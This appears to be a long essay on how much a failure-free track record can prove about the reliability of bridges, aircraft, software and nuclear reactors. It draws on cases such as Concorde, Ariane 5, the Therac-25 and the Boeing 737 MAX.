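Most people would rightly give a well-kept 50-year-old bridge better than even odds of standing for another 50 years. Their confidence beyond even odds has to come from evidence other than its 50 years without failure.

An engineer's prior knowledge can be measured in the same units as the record. Suppose it is worth B hours of failure-free running, so that before any test the engineer gives the system a B/(B + t) chance of lasting t hours. After a clean test of t0 hours, the chance is (B + t0)/(B + t0 + t). For an even chance of a million further hours after a 1,000-hour test, B must be 999,000, which means the engineer already gave the system an almost even chance before the test. A failure during the test could still have revealed a bad system, but passing it adds almost nothing.

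A strong prior is legitimate if there is evidence behind it. A bridge engineer can appeal to the theory of structures together with a safety factor, to a trial in which the contractor parked loaded lorries on the new deck, or to the records of similar bridges. Each of these needs its own support. The theory has to be sound where the engineer applies it, and the other bridges have to be similar in fact, which can be hard to establish. A useful check is whether the engineer would have held the same belief if the bridge had been bad. If so, the belief is a poor ground for trust. A commuter's calm after years of crossings can't serve as a prior because it came from the record, so using it would count the same crossings twice.

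Engineers most often appeal to good working practice as their prior, but in software its value is hard to quantify. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that there was little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that programmers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

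### A billion hours

The airliner target of one failure in a billion flight hours prompted the 1993 paper. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, who studies the regulation of dangerous technologies at the University of Bristol, points out that a single test unit would have to run without failure for over 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. He uses the figure to show that testing alone cannot establish such reliability.

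By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours on average takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. One billion hours is too short, because a system that fails on average once in a billion hours has a 37 per cent chance (e^(−1) ≈ 0.37) of getting through them without a failure, so many systems that miss the target would pass. Reaching 99 per cent confidence takes about 525,000 years. Running a thousand units side by side would cut the 342,000 years to 342.

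Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if designers achieved a very low failure probability, nobody would know until the product had proved itself in extensive use. They later recalled their paraphrase of the official approach to aircraft software, which was that regulators require such a probability, nobody can prove that a system achieves it, and so regulators certify the system by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest alternatives. Operators could use the system while admitting that its safety was uncertain, decide not to use it, or accept a less demanding target at first and openly defend that as a choice about risk.

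The targets have since become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. For a newer British reactor, the proposed limit was once in a billion, which would take three billion demands without a failure to show. Computers can now easily simulate vast numbers of demands, but according to the 2011 paper, the doubt then moves to the simulator and to whatever checks that each answer is right.

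The 2011 paper argues that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system, the evidence and how sure one needs to be. It rejects the fixed limit that many people have cited the 1993 paper as setting, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. It also argues that any claim should state both a failure rate and how strongly the evidence supports it.

### Concorde before and after July 2000

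The supersonic airliner Concorde shows how little a clean record can mean. It began carrying passengers in 1976, and no Concorde crashed for the next 24 years. The industry's usual measure is hull losses per million departures, and Concorde's rate was zero. (A hull loss is an aircraft missing or damaged beyond economic repair.) On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde crashed just after takeoff from Paris, killing 113 people.

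Concorde probably made a little over 80,000 flights in all. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) lists one Concorde hull loss and a rate of 12.05 per million departures, which implies about 83,000 flights by the end of 2000. AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft*, a table on an accident statistics website, gives 80,000. Downer's total of about 50,000 appears to leave out Air France, because British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* puts British Airways' own Concorde flights at just under 50,000. The figure of 83,000 is close enough for the arithmetic.

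Just before the crash, the rule of three put the upper limit on Concorde's loss rate at 3 in 83,000 flights, or 36 per million. With Downer's count, the limit would have been 60 per million. According to Boeing, all jets from 1959 to 2000 averaged 1.75 hull losses per million departures. Concorde's record was therefore consistent with a loss rate twenty times the average. The record did not suggest that Concorde was safer than average either, because a jet with the average loss rate would have had an 86 per cent chance of completing 83,000 flights without a loss.

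The evidence was even weaker when measured in flight hours. If every flight had lasted three and a half hours, roughly the time from London to New York, the whole fleet would have flown about 290,000 hours. That many hours can only show that the rate was below about one catastrophe in 100,000 hours, compared with a target of one in 10 million for an airliner's systems taken together.

Before the crash, Concorde's recorded crash rate was zero, which was misleading. One crash in 83,000 flights gives a rate of 12 per million, but this estimate is very uncertain, because a much safer or much more dangerous aircraft could easily have had exactly one crash in that many flights. The standard 95 per cent range runs from a rate so low that even one crash would be surprising to a rate so high that having only one would be. For Concorde, that range is 0.3 to 67 per million flights, a factor of about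 220, and it includes the average for all jets.

Downer writes that, statistically speaking, the crash made Concorde an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. That is a fair best guess, but an uncertain one. An average jet would have had at least one hull loss in 83,000 flights about 14 per cent of the time. Scheduled passenger flights in the 1990s are a tougher comparison, with 0.71 hull losses or fatal accidents per million departures. At that rate, the chance of one or more in 83,000 flights is still nearly 6 per cent. If Concorde was ten times as dangerous as the average jet, exactly one crash was about 2.7 times as probable as it would be if Concorde was average. This evidence supports Downer's claim only weakly, and someone who thought the design was sound could reasonably have gone on thinking so. His better argument, about how much of the design was new, doesn't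 depend on counting crashes.

### Multiplying small numbers

No one can test for a billion hours, so engineers claim such figures on the basis of redundancy, which means using more than one of everything important. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces this practice to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer out of thousands of unreliable valves. He saw that a system with spare parts could be more reliable than any of its parts.

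Redundancy also lets engineers calculate a probability of failure that would take far more trials to show by testing. If one unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and a second unit can do its job, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. Engineers need 30,000 trials without a failure to show the first figure at the 95 per cent level. They would need 300 million to show the second by testing the pair.

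Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate units gives the probability that they all fail only if the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, which stopped all four of its very reliable engines, one after another. The plane glided until the crew could restart them, and it landed safely at Jakarta. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

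Shared causes of failure take many forms. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and flying fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, each a backup for the others. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, the guidance computer shut down because it could not handle a number that was too large, and an identical computer shut down for the same reason milliseconds later. On a Lockheed L-1011, maintenance staff made the same mistake on all three engines, refitting the oil lines without the rings that prevent leaks.

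Even a rare shared cause can make the calculation badly wrong. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the second unit, the pair fails together about once in a million periods (0.0001 × 0.01), a hundred times as often as multiplying the two units' failure rates would give. To show that shared causes are rare enough to ignore, engineers would have to test the two units together, which would again take 300 million trials.

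A firm that maintains a lift with two brakes can partly account for faults that affect both by counting how often the backup fails when the main brake has actually slipped. That count will include failures caused by oil on both brakes, which testing the backup alone in a clean workshop would miss.

Engineers try to reduce shared causes of failure by making the spare different from the original, but this helps less than one might hope. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people independently write programs to the same requirements. Each program was extremely reliable, but two or more failed together on substantially more tests than chance would predict. Les Hatton, who later reanalysed the data, calculated that a majority vote among three such programs would still be five to nine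 times as reliable as one program alone. Downer concludes that diverse designs in general are safer than identical spares but less safe than truly independent ones would be.

More spares can even make a system less safe. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 per cent. With four it is 3.9 per cent, because the lower risk of losing every engine doesn't make up for having twice as many that can explode. Real engines are far more reliable, but Boeing has argued along the same lines that its 777 is safer with two engines.

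Redundancy is still a good idea, and most flights with a failed engine are not as unlucky as the 747 over the Indian Ocean. But multiplying the failure probabilities of the individual parts gives the chance of losing all of them only if the failures are completely independent. The true chance is usually higher.

### When there may be no fault at all

Under Laplace's rule, no record can show that a method will keep working indefinitely. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m attempts all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. This is because the rule starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, which gives no weight to the possibility that the method never fails.

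Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from that possibility. If a program has no dangerous fault, it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Let P be the probability that it has none, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The chance of n flights without such a failure is then

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

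The second part shrinks towards zero as n grows, but P stays the same. Thorough checking of a program can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion, but it might justify a P of, say, 90 per cent. For a new aircraft type, that could be a much better argument than its test flights. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the life of the whole type, which may mean 100 million flights or more, and testing before certification may provide only a thousand.

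That leaves a 10 per cent chance of a fault with an unknown q. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses the value of q that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. This is a middling value, because a severe fault would probably have shown itself already and a very mild one would probably stay hidden for longer. If P is 90 per cent and the aircraft has already made as many flights as it will make in the next period, the worst fault has about a 49 per cent chance of staying hidden for that long. Even then, the chance of getting through the next period without a failure is at least 97.4 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that an observer with no prior belief should expect. If the record is only a tenth as long as the next period, the chance is at least 92.7 per cent.

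This also suggests how trust in a new airliner could grow step by step. Rushby and colleagues argue that certification requires evidence only for the first six months or so, while the fleet is small, rather than for the type's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports the next six months, with more aircraft. In their view, this is how software certification in civil aviation actually works. The account is plausible, but it means that the passengers in each period supply the evidence for the passengers in the next. If the fleet grows very fast, each period's record will also be short compared with the amount of flying that follows.

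The whole argument also depends on P. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many out of 100 similar systems they thought would ever fail, and by counting how many systems in service had never failed. They acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses. The 2011 complaint about missing figures applies fully here, because a figure of 90 per cent is only as reliable as the evidence that careful checking finds faults.

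### When one success copies another

The arithmetic so far assumes that each use is a separate trial and that the chance of failure stays the same. A bridge that carries the same 12-tonne bus every morning has a few hundred successes after a year, but they are close to one trial repeated, and they are very little evidence that it can carry a 40-tonne lorry.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor who suspects this kind of copying can become less confident as successes accumulate. If one success makes the next one likely, even a rather unreliable system can produce a very long clean run. As the run gets longer, copying becomes a better explanation of it than a low failure rate, unless the assessor was already fairly sure that the system was reliable. Salako and Zhao call further testing futile for an assessor without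 that initial confidence. In some cases, a few failures scattered through the run would be more reassuring than none, presumably because they would show that the trials weren't simply repeating one another.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the statistical approach to software except in special cases. They give the example of a program with an error that appears only on 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. By the rule of three, its failure rate should be below 1 in 11,680 per hour, but it is certain to fail the next day. They also object to treating a million copies that run for an hour as equal to one copy that runs for a million hours. The same objection applies to structures, since observing a thousand new bridges for a year does not show what corrosion will do in the fiftieth.

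The leap-year example is sound, but it shows that the rule's conditions matter. Ladkin, who defends the statistics, insists on the same conditions. Past use has to match future use exactly, and someone has to notice and record every failure. He describes a developer who told assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite positioning signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of failure-free use in places with good reception would have revealed the problem.

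### What a fleet can show

A large fleet can log enough hours to demonstrate a very low failure rate within a practical time. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 30,660 jets, which flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that rate they would log a billion hours in under 13 years. A type with 1,000 aircraft flying the average amount would take about twelve years to log 30 million. If its systems caused no catastrophe in that time, the record would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause fewer than one per 10 million hours.

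A failure rate can be estimated precisely when there have been many failures. Since 1959, jets have made 998 million departures, and 520 of those ended in a hull loss that killed someone. The rate is 0.52 per million, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.48 to 0.57. For Concorde, the upper end of the range was 220 times the lower end.

Even so, all the world's flying is only about enough to test the billion-hour figure for a single failure condition. Daniels and Tudor base their case for the existing software standards on service experience. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not blamed a single hull loss in passenger service on software that failed to do what its requirements specified. The rule of three applies to this record too. Boeing's figures imply that jets flew about 1.36 billion hours from 2001 to 2025. If all those hours counted and no such loss occurred in them, the upper limit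 would be about 2.2 losses per billion hours, which is impressive but still not quite one per billion.

What a record without failures can prove also depends on what counts as a failure. Daniels and Tudor's record doesn't include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, because the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were dangerous. Boeing's 2026 table shows no hull losses for the 787, but it leaves out Air India Flight 171, a 787 that crashed in June 2025, because the international group that classifies accidents still listed the cause as undetermined. A passenger who wants to know how often 787s crash would count that crash.

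Bridges and dams build up evidence much more slowly, since each structure adds only one year to its record each year. The council's bridge has stood for 50 years, which gives a limit of 6 per cent a year. If the council owns 2,000 bridges that have each stood for 50 years, it has 100,000 bridge-years without a collapse, and the limit drops to 3 in 100,000 a year. The council can claim that figure only if the bridges are similar enough for their records to be combined.

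## When the record belongs to a different design

To claim a lower risk than its one bridge's record supports, the council has to use the records of other bridges. The third premise of the everyday argument is that those bridges are of the same kind as this one. That is a judgment, and the estimated risk can depend heavily on how someone makes it.

### One bridge, four estimates

Suppose the council's bridge is a 50-year-old steel truss, a frame of straight bars joined in triangles, with a main span of 120 metres. Suppose also that the country has a register of every road bridge and every collapse over the past 20 years. The invented figures below illustrate what happens as the reference class gets narrower.

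| Reference class | Bridge-years on record | Collapses | Estimated risk per year | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road bridges | 2,000,000 | 40 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 37,000 |
| Steel trusses | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400 |
| Steel trusses spanning over 100 metres | 4,000 | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 158,000 to 1 in 720 |
| Steel trusses spanning over 100 metres, aged 50 or more | 600 | 0 | No collapses to count | Anything up to 1 in 200 |

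The best estimate for the same bridge rises more than twelvefold from the top row to the third. The bottom row describes the council's bridge most closely, but it is nearly useless because so few bridges are in that class. The counts alone don't settle which class's failure rate applies to the bridge, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Here that would probably be steel trusses, which had ten collapses. But reliability is a matter of degree, and a council that wanted its bridge to look safe could quote the top row's figure of 1 in 50,000 without lying.

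The choice of which bridges to compare also depends on what makes bridges collapse. It makes sense to group them by span or age, which can affect strength, but not by paint colour. Suppose seven of the ten truss collapses happened when tall lorries hit the part of the frame above the road. If the council's bridge carries its road on top of the frame, an engineer could fairly exclude those seven and estimate the risk at 3 in 100,000. But someone who wants a bridge to look safer could use the same reasoning to exclude inconvenient collapses.

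### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers meet this problem whenever they want to reuse a component in a new product. If it has worked for years elsewhere, they may argue that it is "proven in use" and needs less testing. A European railway signalling standard, for example, recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for components in its two most demanding safety classes.

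In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) worked out when such an argument is statistically sound. A program always gives the same output for the same inputs in the same order, but it can still have a failure rate because its inputs vary unpredictably. If a program has several rare, unrelated faults, each triggered only occasionally by outside conditions, a theorem by the mathematician Bronius Grigelionis shows that the combined failures occur at random at a steady average rate. Engineers can then treat the program much like a machine whose parts break at random, and apply the rule of three.

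That rate holds only for one particular set of faults, so it applies only while the product stays the same. Correcting one error may introduce another, and Schäbe and Braband conclude that a component with a corrected error usually counts as a different component. Read strictly, this means that a program with a million failure-free hours has to start counting again from zero after a small repair.

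The failure rate also depends on how often the surroundings trigger the faults, so the record applies only if the conditions of use stay the same too. For example, one program failed when assessors jammed its satellite signals.

The record must also count failures and hours of use accurately. If users report only one failure in ten, a record with no reported failures in *n* uses is compatible with a failure rate as high as 30/*n*, rather than 3/*n*. If the owner of a fleet counts hours for every unit but half of them were in storage, the true upper limit on the failure rate is twice the owner's figure.

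These conditions sound easy to check. In practice, competent engineers have missed violations of all of them.

### Ariane 5 and the faster climb

Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, after both guidance units shut down. Its designers had taken the units, which measure the rocket's position and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software that caused the shutdown served no purpose once the rocket had left the ground.

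The software aligned the unit's sensors on the launch pad. The engineers of earlier Ariane rockets had kept it running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the designers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

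The software repeatedly calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The designers had found seven numbers that might be too large for such a conversion. To save computing power, they protected only four of the conversions, reasoning that the other three numbers were physically limited or had a large margin. The horizontal speed number was one of those three, and their reasoning was right for Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large for the format.

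Ariane 4's record was thin in any case. Schäbe and Braband count 116 launches over its whole career, which ended in 2003, with three losses from other causes. By the rule of three, even 116 launches without a guidance failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 39. But a thousand more Ariane 4 launches would not have helped, because the number could never get too big on its flight path. The record would have been just as good whether or not the unit could cope with Ariane 5, so it was clearly a poor basis for trusting the unit there.

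A ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's flight path would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one because the project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the guidance unit's specification. The engineers who simulated complete flights had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their technical reasons but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate testing or use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. Investigators later ran the software on the ground with the real flight data, and it failed in the same way.

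The old record didn't reveal the fault, and it was part of the reason engineers skipped the tests that would have found it.

### The Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, letters and regulators' files to reconstruct a case in which the software's job stayed similar but the machine around it changed. The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses on six occasions, causing deaths and serious injuries.

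Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were older French designs with a computer added for convenience. They could work without the computer, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that stop the machine from operating in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on the computer for safety and decided not to duplicate all of the interlocks. One programmer wrote the software, which built on the Therac-6 program and included some routines from the Therac-20.

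The Therac-20 had the same software error that investigators later linked to patients' deaths on the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas. The older machine's hardware interlocks kept the error from hurting anyone, so nobody discovered it until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together. Likewise, a lift may have a good record because its backup brake catches every slip. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

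AECL's analysts seem to have been sure of the software. They left any remaining programming errors out of their 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when pressed, explained that this meant "2,700 hours of use". By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one every 900 hours.

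The Therac-25 also had a short record of its own. Schäbe and Braband guess that the 11 machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose and 100,000 by the time of the last. On those figures, a careful observer just before the first overdose could have ruled out only overdose rates above 6 in 100,000 treatments, and the actual rate was 6 in 100,000. For comparison, the general standard for safety electronics requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for its lowest safety class.

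Failure reporting was also poor. The first patient to receive an overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL about a fault in the way the machine spread its beam, its engineers said it could not happen. In February 1986, AECL wrote to a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. By then it had known for seven months about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Leveson and Turner recount that AECL had modified the Yakima machine because of the Hamilton case before the first overdose at Yakima. A hospital that asked about the machine's record could therefore get a false answer from the only party in a position to know.

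Leveson and Turner had little information about how AECL managed the software's development, so they partly inferred the company's reasoning. Their conclusion about reuse doesn't depend on those inferences. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system in which a program runs, and that in many cases rewriting a program may be safer than reusing it.

### The 737 MAX and the family certificate

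Boeing built the first 737 in the 1960s, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. The manufacturer of a derived model can ask the FAA to amend the existing type's certificate instead of issuing a new one. Changed parts, and the parts those changes affect, must meet current rules unless the FAA grants an exception, for instance because compliance would be impractical. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes this process in detail.

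The MAX's most important change was its engines, which were larger and more efficient. The 737 sits low because its designers expected passengers to board by stairs and ground crew to lift bags in by hand. To leave enough room above the ground, Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres, when the nose was already high relative to the oncoming air, this tended to push it higher. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

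The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The first crash came only 17 months after the MAX began carrying passengers.

The 737's long record was good evidence about much of the 737 MAX, but it was no evidence about MCAS, which no earlier 737 had. This was easy to overlook, partly because officials assessed the changes piece by piece. Boeing listed 201 significant changes in 2012, and the FAA agreed that together they amounted to a significant change to the product. But an international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA's process, though adequate for individual changes, didn't properly address their combined effects or how pilots would cope. Even after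 the crashes, an FAA web page described the MAX as having "minor changes" from the previous model.

The other was Boeing's description of MCAS as an extension of the speed trim function on earlier 737s. The description was technically correct, but notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting show that employees also worried that stressing the system's newness could have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new.

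Boeing had a strong reason to want the MAX treated as the same aircraft for pilots to fly. It had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines, its main American customer, by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older model. FAA guidance expects pilots to react within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had passed this result to the FAA, airlines or pilots.

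A range of experts consulted by a special committee that the US transport department set up consistently said that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect" and pointed out that the FAA had excused the MAX from newer safety rules, including one on warnings to the crew. New types have commonly had a central system for displaying and ranking faults since 1982, but the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical. Some experts think such a system might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of both aircraft that crashed.

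A new certificate would probably have meant better warnings. But American accident investigators were concerned that regulators did not require modern methods of assessing pilots' reactions even for entirely new aircraft. A new certificate might therefore have rested on the same mistaken assumption about how fast pilots respond.

### Why jetliners are usually predictable

Records can carry over from one design to the next, and airliners are the best evidence of this. Downer's explanation begins with a puzzle he calls the aviation paradox. Tests and calculations cannot establish the billion-hour figure, yet airliners in service have generally been about as reliable as the official assessments predicted.

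His solution is that regulators really rely on how earlier aircraft have performed, not on the tests and calculations. They satisfy themselves that the changes won't make matters worse and assume that the new type will do about as well, much as insurers use past claims to price next year's policies.

Insurers need a large number of similar cases, and aviation provides them. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, some for 20 hours a day. Manufacturers are also slow to change designs. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised big savings in weight and fuel, but manufacturers put them in airliners only after air forces had used them for decades. Downer calls this reluctance "design stability."

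The industry is also unusually thorough in investigating its failures, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years. Airliners have oval windows partly because two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954. Investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. The historian Edward Constant calls this habit of learning from failure recursive practice.

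Rare faults show up only over a great many flying hours, and what investigators learn from them is often very specific, such as how metal cracks around a particular pattern of rivets in salty, humid air. That lesson helps the next aircraft only if it has similar rivets. A manufacturer that starts afresh therefore loses both the statistics and the lessons. Concorde had little in common with other airliners and made few flights, so it could benefit from neither.

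This standard is looser than Schäbe and Braband's, under which every correction makes a different product. Regulators accept that the new aircraft differs from the old one, but bet that small, careful changes will rarely make it much worse. This has worked for decades, though Downer acknowledges that even modest innovations sometimes prove fatal.

The MAX is an awkward case for the theory because it shows that keeping a design stable can create new risks. Boeing added MCAS because it had kept a low-slung airframe from the 1960s and fitted much bigger engines to it. People also disagree about how stable airliner designs are. Downer cites a study by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi in which many aviation engineers described the move to composites as a radical innovation. He takes this as a sign of how conservative the industry is, but it could equally mean that he defines "stable" too loosely.

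### Why reactors are harder

Downer rejects the argument, sometimes made by defenders of nuclear power, that a society able to build safe airliners can build safe reactors. He thinks the comparison fails because there are too few reactors and their designs vary too much. He calculates that even if all of the roughly 400 commercial reactors in 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined operating hours would be about a tenth of what is needed to prove the required reliability.

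Nuclear reactors differ from one another far more than airliners do. Some are cooled by ordinary water kept under pressure, some let the water boil, and others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt even nominally identical plants to the earthquake and flood risks of their sites. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and calculations, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) extends the argument to other technologies that could fail catastrophically, including deep-sea drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence.

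One reply from the engineering side is Constant's observation that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever philosophers may think of the tests. Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian, similarly argues that engineers seek what is useful more than what is true, so gaps in their knowledge seldom matter. Downer accepts this for most engineering, but a claim that a meltdown is extraordinarily unlikely is a claim of near certainty, and then small gaps matter a great deal.

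A reliability engineer could make a better reply by changing the reference class from reactors to their parts. There may be only a few hundred reactors, but they contain many thousands of pumps, valves and emergency generators, and operators log how often these fail. They can also count near misses, as the lift company counts slips of the main brake. This is a strong argument for trusting the parts, and it gives regulators far more to go on than the number of meltdowns. But parts, like aircraft engines, can fail together. At Fukushima, assessors had misjudged both the tsunami risk and the independence of the backup generators.

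After Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, many nuclear specialists also argued that the accident belonged to a different class because the plant differed from plants elsewhere. That can be a good argument, just as lorry strikes can be left out when assessing a bridge with no frame above its road. But Downer notes that if an old plant's accident is not evidence about a new plant, its trouble-free years aren't either. Anyone who discards the accidents also has to discard the trouble-free years of plants like the ones that had them. That leaves a well-matched class with hardly any data, like those near the bottom of the table of bridges.

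If the whole record counts, it is not encouraging. Downer cites estimates that serious meltdowns have historically occurred about once in 3,000 reactor-years, or between once in 1,300 and once in 3,600, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. At the rate of one in 3,000, a fleet of 400 reactors would have a serious meltdown about every seven or eight years on average.

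Supporters of nuclear power could accept such a figure and argue that it is tolerable. A meltdown need not be a public disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Other ways of generating electricity also kill people. This argument is close to one of the options that Littlewood and Strigini considered honest, accepting a less demanding target and defending it openly. But supporters would have to give up the claim that meltdowns are too unlikely to plan for.

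Countries could also build reactors that are more alike, as France did with most of its fleet. Lessons from one reactor would then be easier to apply to others, but collecting good statistics would still take a long time. Fifty identical reactors running for 40 years without a meltdown would provide 2,000 reactor-years of experience, which by the rule of three is too little to rule out a rate of one meltdown per 670 reactor-years.

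Downer's argument that nobody can know how reliable reactors are as well as we know it for airliners holds up fairly well against these replies. He also concludes that reactors are probably less reliable, because their designers have had fewer chances to find hidden mistakes. That is plausible but less well supported. Designers who know they have little experience to draw on can leave more room for error, and the lack of a long record doesn't show whether they have left enough.

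### What to ask about sameness

People often judge whether two machines are the same by their name. "Therac", "Ariane" and "737" each covered machines that differed in important ways, and the 737 name has lasted for half a century. Manufacturers choose names for commercial reasons, and they may also present the same product as new to one audience and familiar to another. When Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, it promoted customers' enthusiasm for a "new airplane" in its press release, while its plan for pilots depended on how little had changed.

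Appearance is no better a guide. Jetliners look alike because their designers build on earlier types, but a passenger at the gate could not have seen MCAS, and neither could a patient on the treatment table have seen which interlocks AECL had left out. A refurbished cabin or new paint is much easier to notice and usually matters much less.

A layperson can judge a new design better by asking how it differs from the one that earned the good record. What is the biggest change, and how was it tested? Will the new version have to work faster, carry more or operate somewhere else? Has anyone removed a safeguard that used to catch mistakes? If earlier versions had failed, who would have recorded the failures, and would they have disclosed them?

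Few people will get to ask an aircraft manufacturer these questions, and fewer could check the answers. But a patient can ask a hospital, and a resident can ask a council about its bridge. Even someone with no training can tell whether the reply is specific. A resident who hears that the bridge is the same but lorries are a third heavier than in 1975 knows what to ask next, while one who hears only that the council's engineers have been building bridges for a hundred years has learned nothing about this bridge.

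## Whether working well shows that the theory is right

If the council finds enough bridges that are truly similar to its own, their record is a good reason to expect its bridge to keep standing. According to the fourth premise of the everyday argument, that record also proves that the field's claims are correct, but builders have often made things that worked for centuries without knowing why. People need this premise only when engineers go beyond what they have already tried.

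### Churches built with a rope

Masons built the Sainte-Chapelle in Paris in the mid-thirteenth century, with about 400 tons of stone in its ceiling, arches and pillars. The head mason probably could not read. In *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public*, a speech to fellow engineers, Hammack (2021) describes how such a mason decided how thick to make the walls that held up an arch. He laid a rope along the curve of the arch, cut it to length, folded it in three and marked the folds. He then put the rope back on the arch, ran a straight line from one mark down to the nearer foot of the arch, and extended the line by the same length. He made the wall as thick as the horizontal distance from the foot of the arch to the end of the line.

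Hammack puts the result at a little more than a fifth of the span. The rope gives exactly a quarter for a round arch and less for a pointed arch, which is sensible because pointed arches push outwards less.

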